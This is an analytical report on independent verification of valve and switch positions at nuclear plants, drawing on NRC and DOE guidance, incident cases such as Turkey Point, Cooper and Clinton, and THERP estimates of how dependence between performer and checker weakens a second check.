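DOE warns in the handbook that either party may relax because the other is there. The operator may reach for the valve a little less carefully, expecting a colleague to object if it is the wrong one, while the colleague only glances at the label, assuming the operator has read it. If both do this, the label may get less attention than one careful operator working alone would give it. For this reason, Ameren reminds its staff that a peer-check does not relieve the performer of self-checking.

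DOE also warns that overuse leads to complacency. A peer-check on every valve can become as automatic as a self-check repeated all shift, so it seems better to reserve peer-checks for steps where an error would matter. Plants have an incentive to keep adding checks, however, because adding one to a procedure after an incident is easier than removing one, which requires a signed justification.

Separating the two people helps less with this problem than with influence. The operator who shuts valve A still knows that a verifier is coming, and the verifier still knows that a qualified operator has already been there. Freedom of thought removes only what the verifier would have learned by watching this action, so the verifier still has a general expectation that colleagues get things right. Ito notes that people's attention lapses during repetitive verification and that they may be reluctant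 to question a trusted colleague's work. Both can happen to a verifier who is alone at the valve.

### Doubtful cases of independence

Suppose the verifier walks to the valve with the operator, looks away while the operator turns the handwheel, and then checks the valve's position. This is not independent verification, because the two were not separated by distance or by any significant time. The operator chose which valve they went to, and that choice is the most likely source of error when two valves look alike. The check is also worse than concurrent verification, because a verifier who looks away cannot stop a wrong action. Coming back alone ten minutes later would only partly help, since the verifier would probably return to the same valve.

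The definitions require the verifier to be a separate qualified person but set no minimum rank, so they do not exclude junior operators. DOE wanted verifiers to have specific training on the systems they verify and on verification techniques, and wrote that operating experience alone may not be enough. By that standard, a junior operator with this training is better qualified to verify a valve than an experienced operator without it.

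A junior operator may defer to a senior one. In a peer-check or a concurrent verification, the junior operator may have to tell a senior colleague to stop when that colleague's hand is already on the valve. Deference is probably a smaller problem in independent verification, because the verifier reports any mismatch to the supervisor and doesn't have to confront anyone or decide who was wrong. But a junior verifier who sees a respected colleague's initials on the checklist may still attribute a mismatch to a hard-to-read indicator rather than to a mistake by the colleague.

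### Instruments and tests in place of a visit

A control room light that shows valve A as shut does not depend on what the operator believes, and in that sense it provides freedom of thought. Reading it also involves no radiation dose. But an indicator that is completely independent of the operator can still be wrong because of a fault in the sensor, the wiring or the display, and DOE knew of such faults that had gone undetected for a significant length of time.

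Organizations differ on how far to trust a remote indicator. In its 1984 notice, the NRC accepted a positive control-room indication for one of the two verifications. DOE's 1993 guide was stricter and said the verifier should go to the equipment unless radiation, another hazard or some other overriding factor prevented it. Even then, the verifier should back up the remote indicator with other evidence where possible. At Callaway, the verifier can either confirm the component's condition on the spot or observe its results, such as flow downstream of an open valve, and Ameren's steps state no preference.

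Inferring a component's position from its effects can mislead even when every instrument works. Voltage on a circuit does not prove that a particular breaker is closed if the circuit has another source of power. Flow through a pipe shows that a valve is at least partly open, but not that it is fully open. Low pressure in pump A's steam line is consistent with valve A being shut, but another closed valve further upstream could produce the same reading. DOE therefore recommended combining such readings with a physical check whenever possible.

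A functional test can be much stronger evidence. DOE accepts one in place of a verifier only if someone has shown conclusively that the test proves the components are in their required positions, a condition close to the NRC's. A full-flow test can do that for the valves on a pump's normal flow path, but a recirculation test cannot, and it may also leave the pump's external cooling or backup lubrication pumps untested.

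DOE counts a routine periodic test as independent verification because the test is separate from the work that set the equipment's position. But if the testers change a valve's position during the test, the test no longer counts, and someone has to verify the new position separately, because the testers could have left the valve in the wrong position.

EPRI has tried to replace the second visit with a camera. Ito describes a prototype in which the worker photographs each component with a tablet after operating it. The software compares the photograph with a laser-scanned 3D model, determines whether the component is open or closed, and lets the worker continue only once the current step is complete. In trials at the Bellefonte site in Alabama, the prototype correctly identified component states in every procedure tested. The procedures covered two types of valve, lighting switches and breakers.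 EPRI then planned a second round of tests, using video, at the Catawba plant in South Carolina.

Ito calls this "fully independent verification". That is fair for the valve's position, because the worker's intention does not affect the software's reading. But the worker chooses what to photograph, and Ito does not explain how the software identifies the component in the picture. Valves A and B are the same shape, so a worker who shut valve B instead of valve A and photographed it would give the software a clear picture of a shut valve. The system would need a separate way to identify the component, such as reading its label.

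## How independent verification has failed at nuclear plants

In his 1994 technical report, Israel collected more than 190 reports of mispositioned equipment at US plants from 1990 to 1993. In some cases, a verifier had signed that the equipment was in the right position. The review followed a $100,000 fine at the Catawba plant, where operators had refilled the reactor's cooling system while its pressure instruments were shut off.

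About half of the reports came from the plants, which have to notify the NRC when an event passes a set threshold. The rest came from NRC inspectors. Most of the cases involved valves, and about 15% involved more than one component.

Israel warned that the total does not show how often equipment ends up in the wrong position. One company told him it had recorded ten times as many cases as it had reported, and he explained that an error on a single train usually falls below the reporting threshold. He therefore estimated that the total could be about 2,000. That is probably too high even if every company resembled this one, because the multiple applies only to the half of the cases that plants reported themselves, and ten times that half is closer to 1,000.

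Israel also did not count how many of the errors a verifier had missed, so his report is better evidence of how verification fails than of how often it fails.

### Verifiers who were not independent

In 1993, NRC inspectors at the River Bend plant in Louisiana watched operators restore an emergency cooling system after a test. The performer handed the verifier the procedure, pointed to the switches to check and asked for an independent verification. The plant required the verifier to work out of the performer's sight and hearing. The performer did not seem to realize that pointing to the switches could defeat the check, and the fact that this happened in front of inspectors suggests that it was normal practice.

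At Turkey Point in the same year, staff found five valves closed in the system that controls the volume and chemistry of the reactor's cooling water. The paperwork showed that a second operator had independently verified them as open. The two operators said they had aligned the valves together, although the plant's procedures and training called for them to work separately. The inspectors concluded that aligning the valves together did not violate NRC requirements.

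Israel learned from several plants that the shift supervisor usually decided how to carry out a verification. If there was time, a second person went out later with a checklist, but when time was short, the verifier accompanied the person doing the work. Plants therefore tended to give up independence under time pressure, when errors are probably more likely.

Instrument technicians generally worked with the verifier beside them. The plants argued that nobody can write out troubleshooting steps in advance, so the technicians had no detailed checklist and relied heavily on the verifier to watch and remember what they disconnected. At Catawba, technicians closed the valves to the pressure instruments in February 1990 and left them closed when they finished their work two weeks later. In March, the control room readings did not show the pressure rising as operators filled the reactor vessel.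 The same instruments were supposed to open relief valves automatically, so that protection was also lost. Relief valves elsewhere kept the pressure within acceptable limits.

### Signatures without a proper check

Israel concluded that verifiers had apparently signed falsely in four other cases, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others.

The clearest example is from Braidwood in Illinois, where a performer and a verifier set out to isolate a filter on Unit 2 but went to the Unit 1 valve room. When an operator later tried to change the filter, it came partly out of its housing and contaminated water spilled. Checking the valves properly required several sets of protective clothing. The plant found that the verifier had taken too few, and concluded that the verifier had tried to check the valves from outside the contaminated area. This evidence was useful because it did not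 depend on anyone's memory.

At Comanche Peak in Texas, inspectors found all four feedwater isolation valves open after a test. Someone had signed the step verifying that the valves were shut, although nobody had done the earlier steps to restore the system. According to a note on the shift turnover sheet, the valves were to be closed after staff recharged some nitrogen cylinders. The delay was deliberate, but the operator at the controls did not know about it, and the signed procedure showed the work as complete.

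Another case at Turkey Point, in 1993, involved a valve that the NRC's inspection report identifies as part of the fire water supply. One operator signed that the valve was locked closed, and an experienced senior reactor operator signed as verifier 17 minutes later. An inspector then found it locked open. Israel took this as a false signature, but the verifier could also have gone to the wrong valve or misjudged the valve's position.

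The fourth case, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 1990, is weaker still. An operator noticed that a pump motor was unusually hot. A cooling water outlet valve was closed when it should have been open, and a valve 15 feet away was open when it should have been closed. Two operators had signed for the outlet valve about a week earlier. They may have gone together to the wrong valve and both signed in good faith.

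Plants usually did not establish why a verifier had signed. Israel suggested haste, boredom and reluctance to put on protective clothing, and he noted that verifiers normally find the equipment in the correct position. They therefore have little reason to expect an error. At one plant, all four emergency feedwater control valves stayed in the wrong position for four days and 11 shift changes. Staff later supposed that everyone had thought the positions were right because all four were the same.

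### The wrong steam valves at Turkey Point

The 1983 error at Turkey Point, which left Unit 3 at full power without emergency feedwater, shows how several checks can miss the same valves. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty*, the two tags that the operator received on 14 April referred to both the valves on the new steam lines (001B and 001C) and those on the older lines (3-084A and 3-086B). Five days later, when the operator found the older valves closed and tagged, valve 001B was closed but had no tag, and valve 001C was open.

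The plant's procedure required independent verification of the tagging, and the NRC found that nobody had done it. Persinko and Ramey-Smith (1986), in *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events*, wrote instead that staff had verified the valve positions incorrectly for five days. Both accounts can be true, because operators also checked the emergency feedwater system twice per shift, apart from the verification required after tagging. According to Persinko and Ramey-Smith, the operator had looked at the locks on the valves instead of the valve positions.

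Operators would have made some 20 to 30 of these checks in five days, depending on shift length. *Proposed Abnormal Occurrence* (Denton, 1983), an internal NRC memorandum, said their failure to notice the closed valves suggested possible tampering. Florida Power & Light, the plant's owner, had considered tampering and ruled it out. Fatigue is a more ordinary possibility, since the operator had worked seven eight-hour days and nine twelve-hour days without a day off.

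The five days are an assumption. In the letter sent with the notice, NRC's *Proposed Civil Penalty* (1983), the agency said it could not be certain the valves were closed on 14 April, partly because nobody had verified the tagging. It proposed a fine of $100,000 instead of the $320,000 that five separate daily violations could have brought. A verifier could have caught the error, and would have given investigators a dated observation of the valves.

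Six months later, an operator at the same plant was supposed to lock closed two valves on the containment spray system of Unit 3, which was shutting down. This system sprays water inside the containment building to limit pressure after an accident. The operator instead locked closed the matching valves on Unit 4, which was running at power. A replacement operator then found the Unit 3 valves open and closed them, unaware that the Unit 4 valves were also closed. NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-58* (1984) reports that the valves on the two units had identical tags and that the same keys gave access to both. Nobody verified the work, and a routine monthly test revealed the error more than 28 hours later.

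### Poor labels

The notice described many similar errors, and the NRC sent Persinko and Ramey-Smith to find out what caused them. They investigated 35 events in which someone had worked on the wrong unit, the wrong train or sometimes the wrong component. Their team visited ten sites, walked through the events with staff and, where possible, interviewed the people who had made the errors. The results appeared as NUREG-1192.

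Inadequate labels contributed to 19 of the 35 events, or 54%, and were the main contributor in 11. Inadequate training or inexperience contributed to 43% and poor procedures to 37%. Most events had several contributors. At the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, the team found some components identified only by duct tape and marker pen. At LaSalle in Illinois, technicians distrusted the labels on one set of valves and so ignored them.

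These percentages are the team's judgements. The team also did not compare the events with jobs that went well, so it could not show how much a bad label raises the chance of error. If half of all the valves at these plants had poor labels, finding them in half of the events would be little evidence that poor labels make errors more likely. The argument for better labels is still strong, because even a careful operator cannot tell apart two valves with the same tag, and neither can a verifier.

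In four of the events, staff had misunderstood independent verification. Some had done the check side by side, and others had relied on an incorrect indicator, such as a lock. Persinko and Ramey-Smith asked the NRC to clarify what a verifier should observe and to study whether to require good labels. The NRC had no labeling rule for valves and other equipment that workers had to find in the plant. According to NRC's *Issue 102*, the agency told plants to give the problem more attention but closed the matter in 1988 without new requirements.

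### Locked in the wrong position

A lock or seal can show that nobody has moved a valve since someone locked it, but not that the person locked it in the right position. At Turkey Point, operators treated the lock as proof of the position. In 1983, the verification procedures at D.C. Cook made a similar error more likely because they emphasized recording the number on a valve's seal rather than checking the valve itself.

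The NRC's list of valve errors from 1998 to 2008 describes a second case at V.C. Summer. In August 2000 an operator failed to reopen the discharge valve of an emergency feedwater pump after a test, then fitted the tab and red chain that marked it as locked open. The verifier tried the handwheel, but the chain stopped it from turning far enough to show whether the valve was open. This type of handwheel also turns some distance before it moves the valve. The verifier wrongly concluded that the valve was open, and the pump's flow path stayed blocked for seven weeks.

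Following the plant's rules would have prevented this, because they required the verifier to test the valve before anyone locked it. This is an exception to having the performer and verifier work at separate times, because a verifier who waits until the performer has finished may no longer be able to test the valve.

A very similar failure happened at the Cooper plant in Nebraska during a refueling outage in 2016. *Cooper* (Lochbaum, 2017), an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how an operator was supposed to lock two valves open with chains and padlocks but locked them closed, and an independent verifier missed the error. The valves were on one train of the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after shutdown and supplies water in an accident. When the system's pumps are delivering little flow, the open valves let some water circulate,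 which keeps the pumps from overheating.

In late November, workers made their quarterly check of every sealed valve in the plant. They confirmed that the two valves were sealed but did not notice that both were closed. Workers found the error at the next quarterly check, in February 2017, after the train had been impaired for 89 days. The procedure had not made clear that workers must check the position as well as the seal.

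The pumps were not damaged, because no test had run one for more than about two minutes without enough flow, and the plant estimated that damage would take 32 minutes. But the risk was greater than the state of one train suggests. When the NRC announced a special inspection, it noted that operators had also maintained and tested a second residual heat removal system during the same period.

### The diesel nobody restored

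Sometimes a plant never reaches the verification step. In May 2018 the Clinton plant in Illinois was shut down for refueling, and workers had closed two valves that supplied the compressed air an emergency diesel generator needs to start. When staff removed the tags, their instructions were to carry out the procedure for reopening the valves. The senior operator in charge postponed the procedure because the generator's cooling water was still out of service, and wrote in the control room log that it still had to be done.

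According to the NRC (2018), a second senior operator then had a colleague perform only the part of the procedure for replacing some fuses. The colleague returned the paperwork to a third senior operator, who mistook it for the completed procedure and declared the generator available. Staff also skipped a required walkdown of the system because nobody had done maintenance on the generator itself. Three days later, they took the other train's generator out of service, relying on the first generator, which could not start.

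Both generators were unavailable for more than three days. During the six days after staff declared the first one available, five operators toured its room and missed at least 12 chances to notice the closed valves. The valve handles were about six inches long and at knee height, and black plastic straps held them closed. The air pressure gauges read zero. A sixth operator noticed the closed valves and told inspectors that the error was obvious on entering the room.

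These five operators were making general rounds, not acting as independent verifiers, and their list of readings did not include the air pressure. Still, the case shows why people who pass a piece of equipment should not be counted as people who check it. One operator told to read the gauge would probably have found the error on the first tour.

### Briefings, discipline and changes to equipment

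Plants in Israel's review usually responded to an error by disciplining or counseling the people involved. He classed these remedies as soft, together with shift briefings and reminders to follow procedures. His middle group included requiring another verification and adding a space on the tag for the verifier's signature. Hard remedies changed the equipment. Plants fitted rings that marked the correct position of throttle valves, put covers over switches, or installed alarms.

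Plants also often told staff to use STAR, a self-checking method, which Israel did not accept as a substitute for independent verification or automatic status indication. His objection makes sense even if STAR prevents many errors, because telling performers to check their own work does not fix a failed second check.

Clinton's history supports his preference for hard remedies. In 2016, staff removed the tags from a fire suppression valve but left it closed, and nobody carried out the instruction to restore it. An operator found it about four months later. The plant then required its operators to read an order on tracking equipment status. The order stayed in effect for four days. Less than two years later, the diesel's air valves stayed closed for much the same reason. This time the plant sent more memos and held a three-day stand-down, but it also added restoration steps that had to be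 signed and put the air pressure on the list of readings.

Evidence from one plant cannot prove that hard remedies work better, and Israel did not compare the rates at which errors recurred. Hard remedies can also fail. At Indian Point 3 in New York, a position indicator showed a valve fully open, but operators did not trust it and tagged the valve as shut. The plant then fitted reliable indicators. At Turkey Point, Florida Power & Light (1983) gave each unit's locks their own color, put up signs naming the unit, and made separate keys. Those changes make it harder to work on the wrong unit, but they do less to prevent mix-ups between similar equipment within a unit. The NRC (2021) reported that technicians at Turkey Point had skipped verification steps in a work order and worked on the wrong charging pump.

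A verifier needs to know that the component is the right one, that it is in the right position, and that the system will work. The physical and digital aids that plants use, or have tried, help with different parts of this check.

| Aid | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct label, color or key | The worker is at the right unit or component | The component's position |
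| Bar code and hand-held reader | The component matches the one on the worklist | The position, if the worker enters it by hand |
| Marker on a valve stem | The position, without moving the valve | Whether this is the right valve |
| Position sensor with an alarm | The position at all times, without a visit | Equipment with no sensor, and faults in the sensor |
| Camera with image recognition | The position shown in the picture | Which component is in the picture, unless the system reads its label |
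| Lock or seal | Nobody has moved the valve since someone locked it | Whether the position was right at the time |

By 1986, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had put bar codes on 13,000 of its roughly 40,000 manual valves. An operator would scan the code to confirm the valve's identity and enter its new position on a hand-held terminal. This system would catch someone standing at the wrong valve, but not someone at the right valve who wrongly believed it was open. The camera that EPRI tested would catch the second error but not the first, so the two would work well together. Neither would have helped at Clinton, because no one there had started the procedure.

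An alarm can help in that situation because it does not depend on anyone remembering to check. NRC's *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train* covers five events in 1982 and 1983 in which the steam supply to an emergency feedwater pump was shut off with no alarm or other indication in the control room. A position sensor on the steam valve could have revealed each closure at once, before anyone visited the valve.

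A functional test can also replace a visit to the equipment, but only if it works the system as an emergency would. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, a closed valve cut off a pressure switch that protected an emergency feedwater pump. The pump passed several routine tests because operators started it manually, which bypassed the protective circuit. After the reactor tripped in July 2008, the pump was not available to respond automatically. The plant then wired the valve in the correct position.

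### How much these errors matter

Israel found what he called an apparent breakdown in independent verification, but judged its overall effect on safety small and recommended no new measures. He wrote that existing rules covered the problem and that inspectors were already used to citing plants for it.

He supported this judgement with a rough estimate. He assumed that each of 100 plants had 10,000 opportunities a year to misposition something, or 4 million in total over four years. Dividing the roughly 200 known events by 4 million gives a probability of one in 20,000. Using 2,000 events gives one in 2,000. The human error probabilities calculated for mispositioned equipment in an earlier NRC memorandum ranged from one in 1,000 to one in two.

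Israel gave no basis for the 10,000 opportunities, and if the true number were 1,000, his probabilities would be ten times higher. They also leave out most errors that a verifier caught and corrected on the spot, because these would seldom have led to a report. His probabilities are therefore closer to the chance that an error gets past the plant's checks than to the chance that a performer makes one.

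Israel's second calculation is less convincing. About 30 events involved more than one component, which gives a probability of eight in a million per opportunity. He compared this with estimates that a two-train safety system is unavailable between 0.1% and 1% of the time, and concluded that mispositioned equipment adds little to that unavailability. But the figures are not comparable, because his is a probability per opportunity and the estimates are shares of time. Thirty events in 400 plant-years is one per plant about every 13 years. If each lasted five days, a plant would have more than one component out of position about 0.1% of the time.

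That is as high as the lower estimate for a single two-train system, but it is spread over all of a plant's systems, and many of these errors would have left at least one train working. So Israel's conclusion is probably right for the average plant, although it is a poor guide to any particular one. At San Onofre in California, an emergency feedwater pump was out of action for 55 days.

The Clinton case also partly supports him. If the plant had lost its outside power supply while both generators were unavailable, it would have had an immediate blackout. But the NRC found that operators could probably have opened the air valves in time, and they also had a third, smaller generator, portable emergency equipment and diesel-driven fire pumps. The NRC first estimated the added chance of core damage at around one in a million, and later gave the violation a preliminary rating of low to moderate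 safety significance.

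## How much a second check reduces the chance of error

An operator choosing among control-room switches that differ only in their labels picks the wrong one an estimated 3 times in 1,000, according to Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983). If a verifier misses one error in ten, 3 wrong choices in 10,000 jobs would go unnoticed (0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003). A second verifier who also misses one in ten would apparently reduce that to 3 in 100,000.

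Like the argument for duplicate trains, this calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated. The right number to multiply by is the chance that the verifier misses an error the operator has just made. That chance can be much higher than one in ten if both people use the same wrong instruction or the verifier lacks freedom of thought. If verifiers always repeat the operator's error, the error rate stays at 3 in 1,000 however many of them sign.

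### Five levels of dependence

Analysts who estimate accident risk call this link between two people's errors dependence. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), written at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC, divides dependence into five levels as part of their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The 1980 version was a draft for comment, and the final edition followed in 1983.

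The method starts from N, the chance that the verifier would miss an error if the verifier's and performer's errors were independent. Each level of dependence above zero has a formula that raises this chance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, showed that the five formulas share the form a + (1 − a)N and differ only in the weight a. The table applies them to the switch example, with N = 0.1 and a performer who errs 3 times in 1,000.

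| Level of dependence | Weight a | Chance that the verifier misses the error | With N = 0.1 | Undetected errors per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.00044 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.00069 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.00165 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.003 |

The weight can be read as the share of occasions on which the verifier repeats the performer's error. Under high dependence, this happens half the time. In the other half, the verifier works independently and misses one error in ten, so the total probability of missing an error is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The check then cuts undetected errors by a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of ten if the two people were independent.

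Dependence also limits how much a better verifier can help. If training reduced N from 0.1 to 0.01, undetected errors would fall tenfold under zero dependence but only 8% under high dependence, from 0.00165 to about 0.00152. Even a verifier with an N of zero would miss half the errors under high dependence, one in seven under moderate dependence and one in twenty under low dependence. A plant with closely linked checkers would gain more by separating them than by training them, since moving from high to low dependence with the original verifier would cut undetected errors almost fourfold.

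The analyst has to choose the level of dependence, and Bell and Swain write that there are no fixed rules for doing so. They advise first deciding whether the two actions are completely independent or completely dependent. If neither is true, the analyst picks low when the case is much closer to independence, high when it is very close to complete dependence, and moderate when it is hard to tell. The analyst can also estimate the percentage of the time that complete dependence will apply and pick the level nearest to it.

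Judging how much one error depends on another relies heavily on knowing the work, as an example from Bell and Swain shows, although it concerns one operator's successive actions rather than a check. From interviews with operators, they concluded that an operator sent to several valves on one floor thinks of them as a single task. They therefore treated forgetting those valves as completely dependent, assuming that an operator who forgets one forgets them all.

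Swain and Guttmann assigned high dependence to two arrangements for checking another person's work. In the first, one person reads the instructions aloud and checks while the other carries them out. They reasoned that the reader's checking is passive. In the second, a series of people check the same routine job one after another. For most other kinds of check, they estimated the chance of a missed error directly instead of assigning a level of dependence.

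### Estimated miss rates for checkers

The next table gives the estimates from the 1980 draft. The last column applies each one to 10,000 jobs in which the performer makes 30 errors.

| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error | Errors left out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.1 | 3 |
| Routine check without written materials | 0.2 | 6 |
| Unusual, one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 | 1.5 |
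| Hands-on check that involves taking a measurement | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Check by the reader in a two-person team | 0.5 | 15 |
| Second check, after a routine check with written materials | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Swain and Guttmann gave no credit for a third checker on a routine task. They also gave little or none for checking one's own work, which fits the low rates of self-correction in the simulator studies. They covered valve positions in a separate chapter, so these figures apply better to switches, settings and written lists than to the two look-alike steam valves.

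In their draft, Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker with written materials misses one error in ten, whether the checker looks over the performer's shoulder or checks the work later. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so the equal figures are not evidence against DOE's preference for separating the performer and the checker.

They relied instead on studies of factory inspectors and on their own experience in weapons production. They kept the assumption in WASH-1400, an earlier reactor risk study, that checkers miss 10% of errors, because they found no data that justified changing it. They doubled the figure to 20% for routine checks without written materials and halved it to 5% for unusual checks, because someone specially asked to check something is likely to be more alert.

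The factory inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects, so a miss rate of 0.1 matches the best of them. Swain and Guttmann argued that nuclear checkers are less passive than typical factory inspectors and usually know exactly what they are looking for. But the factory studies also linked poor detection to defect rates of 1% or less, and an operator who picks the wrong switch 3 times in 1,000 has an error rate well below that. A verifier who nearly always finds the switch in the right position may therefore miss more than one error in ten. Swain and Guttmann gave a range of 0.05 to 0.5 for the routine check with written materials, which would leave 1.5 to 15 of the 30 errors undetected.

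### Counting dependence once

An analyst who takes a miss rate from the table and applies a dependence formula to it may count dependence twice. This would happen with the two figures of 0.5, because Swain and Guttmann chose them to represent high dependence. Putting 0.5 into the high-dependence formula as N would give 0.75, which overstates the undetected errors by half.

The draft is less explicit about 0.1 and 0.2, but it seems best to use them without adjustment too. Swain and Guttmann explain in the same passage that a checker who trusts the operator often misses a clearly visible error, so they had this influence in mind when they set the values. They also multiply the performer's error rate directly by 0.1 in a factory example. The factory studies measured the share of real defects that inspectors missed, which is the kind of number to multiply by.

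If 0.1 does include dependence, that dependence must be low, because moderate dependence never gives a miss rate below one in seven, or about 0.14. A rate of 0.1 is reasonable for a verifier who reads the procedure and examines the switch without help, but too optimistic for one who follows the performer's lead. The higher figures in the first table are a better guide for the second kind of verifier.

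### Repeated checks and empty checks

Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment by Harris and Chaney with experienced inspectors at an electronics plant. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15% more. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing.

If these percentages all refer to the original set of defects, the first inspection missed 55 of every 100 defects, and the second found 15 of those 55. The second inspection therefore missed 73% of the remaining defects, compared with the first inspection's miss rate of 55%. In Yang and Park's formula, that difference corresponds to a weight of about 0.4, fairly close to high dependence. This could happen even if the inspectors did not influence each other, because some defects may have been harder to see.

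The participants knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, but Swain and Guttmann expected less effort from second and later checkers in a plant, who may see the job as "make-work."

All these estimates also assume that someone performs the check. In the factory example, the written procedure required an inspector to look up the correct torque wrench setting independently, then watch the meter while an assembler tightened the part. Instead, the assembler called over an inspector who was a friend, and the inspector asked him what the setting should be. The assembler told him, then tightened the part while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, and after a while the inspector said it was fine.

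Neither the first worker nor the inspector had compared the meter with an independently obtained setting, so the second check added nothing. An analyst who assumed the inspector would catch 90% of errors would have underestimated the undetected errors by a factor of ten.

Empty checks, like dependence, increase the share of errors that go undetected. If one check in ten is only a signature and the verifier misses one error in ten on the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, nearly double the rate if every check were real. The proportion of empty checks could easily be higher than one in ten. Swain and Guttmann estimated that half the time, people don't use a checklist properly, which means doing each step and ticking it off before starting the next. Some reviewers of the draft thought that estimate was too optimistic.

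According to a procedures checklist in the handbook, up to three-quarters of undetected alignment errors occur when staff restore equipment to service. Staff were also less likely to physically verify positions at that stage, so plants may have lost the benefit of a second check when they needed it most.

### A performer who relaxes

The calculation so far keeps the performer's error rate at 3 in 1,000. If performers become less careful because they expect someone to check their work, the check helps only if it catches more errors than the performers add.

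If the verifier misses a fraction m of errors, the check stops helping once the performer's error rate rises by a factor of 1/m. At that point, as many errors get through as when a careful performer works without a verifier. At m = 0.1, the performer's error rate would have to rise tenfold, from 3 errors in 1,000 jobs to 30. At m = 0.55, the figure for high dependence, it would have to rise only 1.8-fold, to about 5.5 errors in 1,000.

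Smaller changes can also remove much of the benefit. If the performer makes 50% more errors, the undetected rate with m = 0.1 is 0.00045, still 85% lower than with no check. With m = 0.55, it is about 0.0025, less than 18% lower.

Swain and Guttmann called it a misconception that a plant might be more reliable without a checker. They argued that the performer would have to make more additional errors than the checker caught, and they knew of no such case in the work they covered. Their argument is convincing for a checker who misses one error in ten, since people are unlikely to make ten times as many errors because a colleague will check their work. It is much weaker for the two-person team in their own table, where doubling the performer's errors would cancel the benefit of the check.

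The argument also treats the verifier's performance as constant. If the performer's errors double to 6 in 1,000 and the verifier also relaxes, so that m rises from 0.1 to 0.55, the undetected error rate becomes 0.0033, slightly worse than for one careful person working alone. The arithmetic shows how much relaxation would cancel the benefit of a second check, but experiments on effort are needed to find out whether people relax that much.

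Swain and Guttmann also noted that a checker may take extra care when the performer is a novice, and suggested using the lower miss rate of 0.05 in such cases. THERP's five levels do not cover this effect, which statisticians call negative dependence. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, propose adding levels for it. They give the example of an operator who fails to start pump A and is then more likely to start pump B correctly.

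### How well founded the numbers are

Herberger and Boring also argue that THERP's formulas can break the laws of probability. In their example, one event has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.04. Even if the second event happens only when the first does, its probability given the first cannot exceed 0.04/0.7, about 0.057. THERP's formula for complete dependence would make it 1.

Their comparison is partly flawed because the formulas they attribute to THERP give the chance of both events, and they compare this with the chance of the second event given the first. The conflict remains after correcting for that, since even low dependence gives 0.088, but it arises only if 0.04 is the second event's overall probability. In the switch example, N is instead the chance that an independent verifier would miss an existing error. The objection therefore does not affect the calculations above, though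 it could matter in a large model that uses the same number for both probabilities.

The lack of data is a more serious problem. Yang and Park write that the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the handbook's error probabilities were extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that the ranges around them reflected judgement. They expected a planned data bank and simulator studies to reduce the uncertainty considerably. Yang and Park report that analysts still use the dependence formulas unchanged more than 40 years later.

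Swain and Guttmann considered their numbers adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices, and for rough comparisons between plants. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from their tables that a verifier who works from the written procedure is better than one who does not. The tables provide much less support for the claim that 3 errors in 10,000 jobs will go undetected.

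### Attempts to measure dependence

Yang and Park have begun to replace the assumed weights with measured ones. They reused data from the experiment that Park and colleagues had analyzed for self-correction. They chose the students' sessions on the more complex simulator because the licensed operators made few errors. In the scenario they studied, each student had to raise the reactor's power from 2% to 50%.

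For each pair of actions, the researchers counted the students who failed the first and the students who failed both. They then calculated the weight that would explain the result if N were 0.001. For example, if half the students who failed the first action also failed the second, the weight is about 50%. The weights for the eight pairs they list range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. This suggests that the low and moderate levels may understate how often errors occur together.

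This evidence is weak because each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both actions. In one pair, only one of 16 students failed the first action, and that student also failed the second, giving a weight of 100%. A pair in which no student failed both actions would have had a weight of zero, but the eight examples include no such pair.

The assumed N of 0.001 probably inflates the weights too. It comes from SPAR-H, another method for estimating human error. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that this value represents simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. In seven of the eight pairs, the second action involved gathering information or planning a response. The students also failed the first action of a pair between 6% and 33% of the time. If their true N was 0.1, the lowest weight would fall from 20% to about 11%.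 A student who understands the plant poorly may fail both actions for that reason, without the first failure causing the second.

Yang and Park also looked for conditions that go with higher or lower dependence. The estimated weight was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display. Similar reasoning supports separating a verifier from a performer, but the study measured one person moving between screens rather than two people checking the same switch. They describe the analysis as preliminary and are adding more data.

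The NRC takes a different approach in its Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), a newer family of methods for estimating human error. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask the analyst to identify how one failure changes the conditions for the next action. The analyst first looks for five possible connections between the two: the same system or function, the same location, the same people, closeness in time, and shared procedures. A verifier who comes an hour after the performer is a different person acting at a different time, but still uses the same procedure on the same equipment in the same location.

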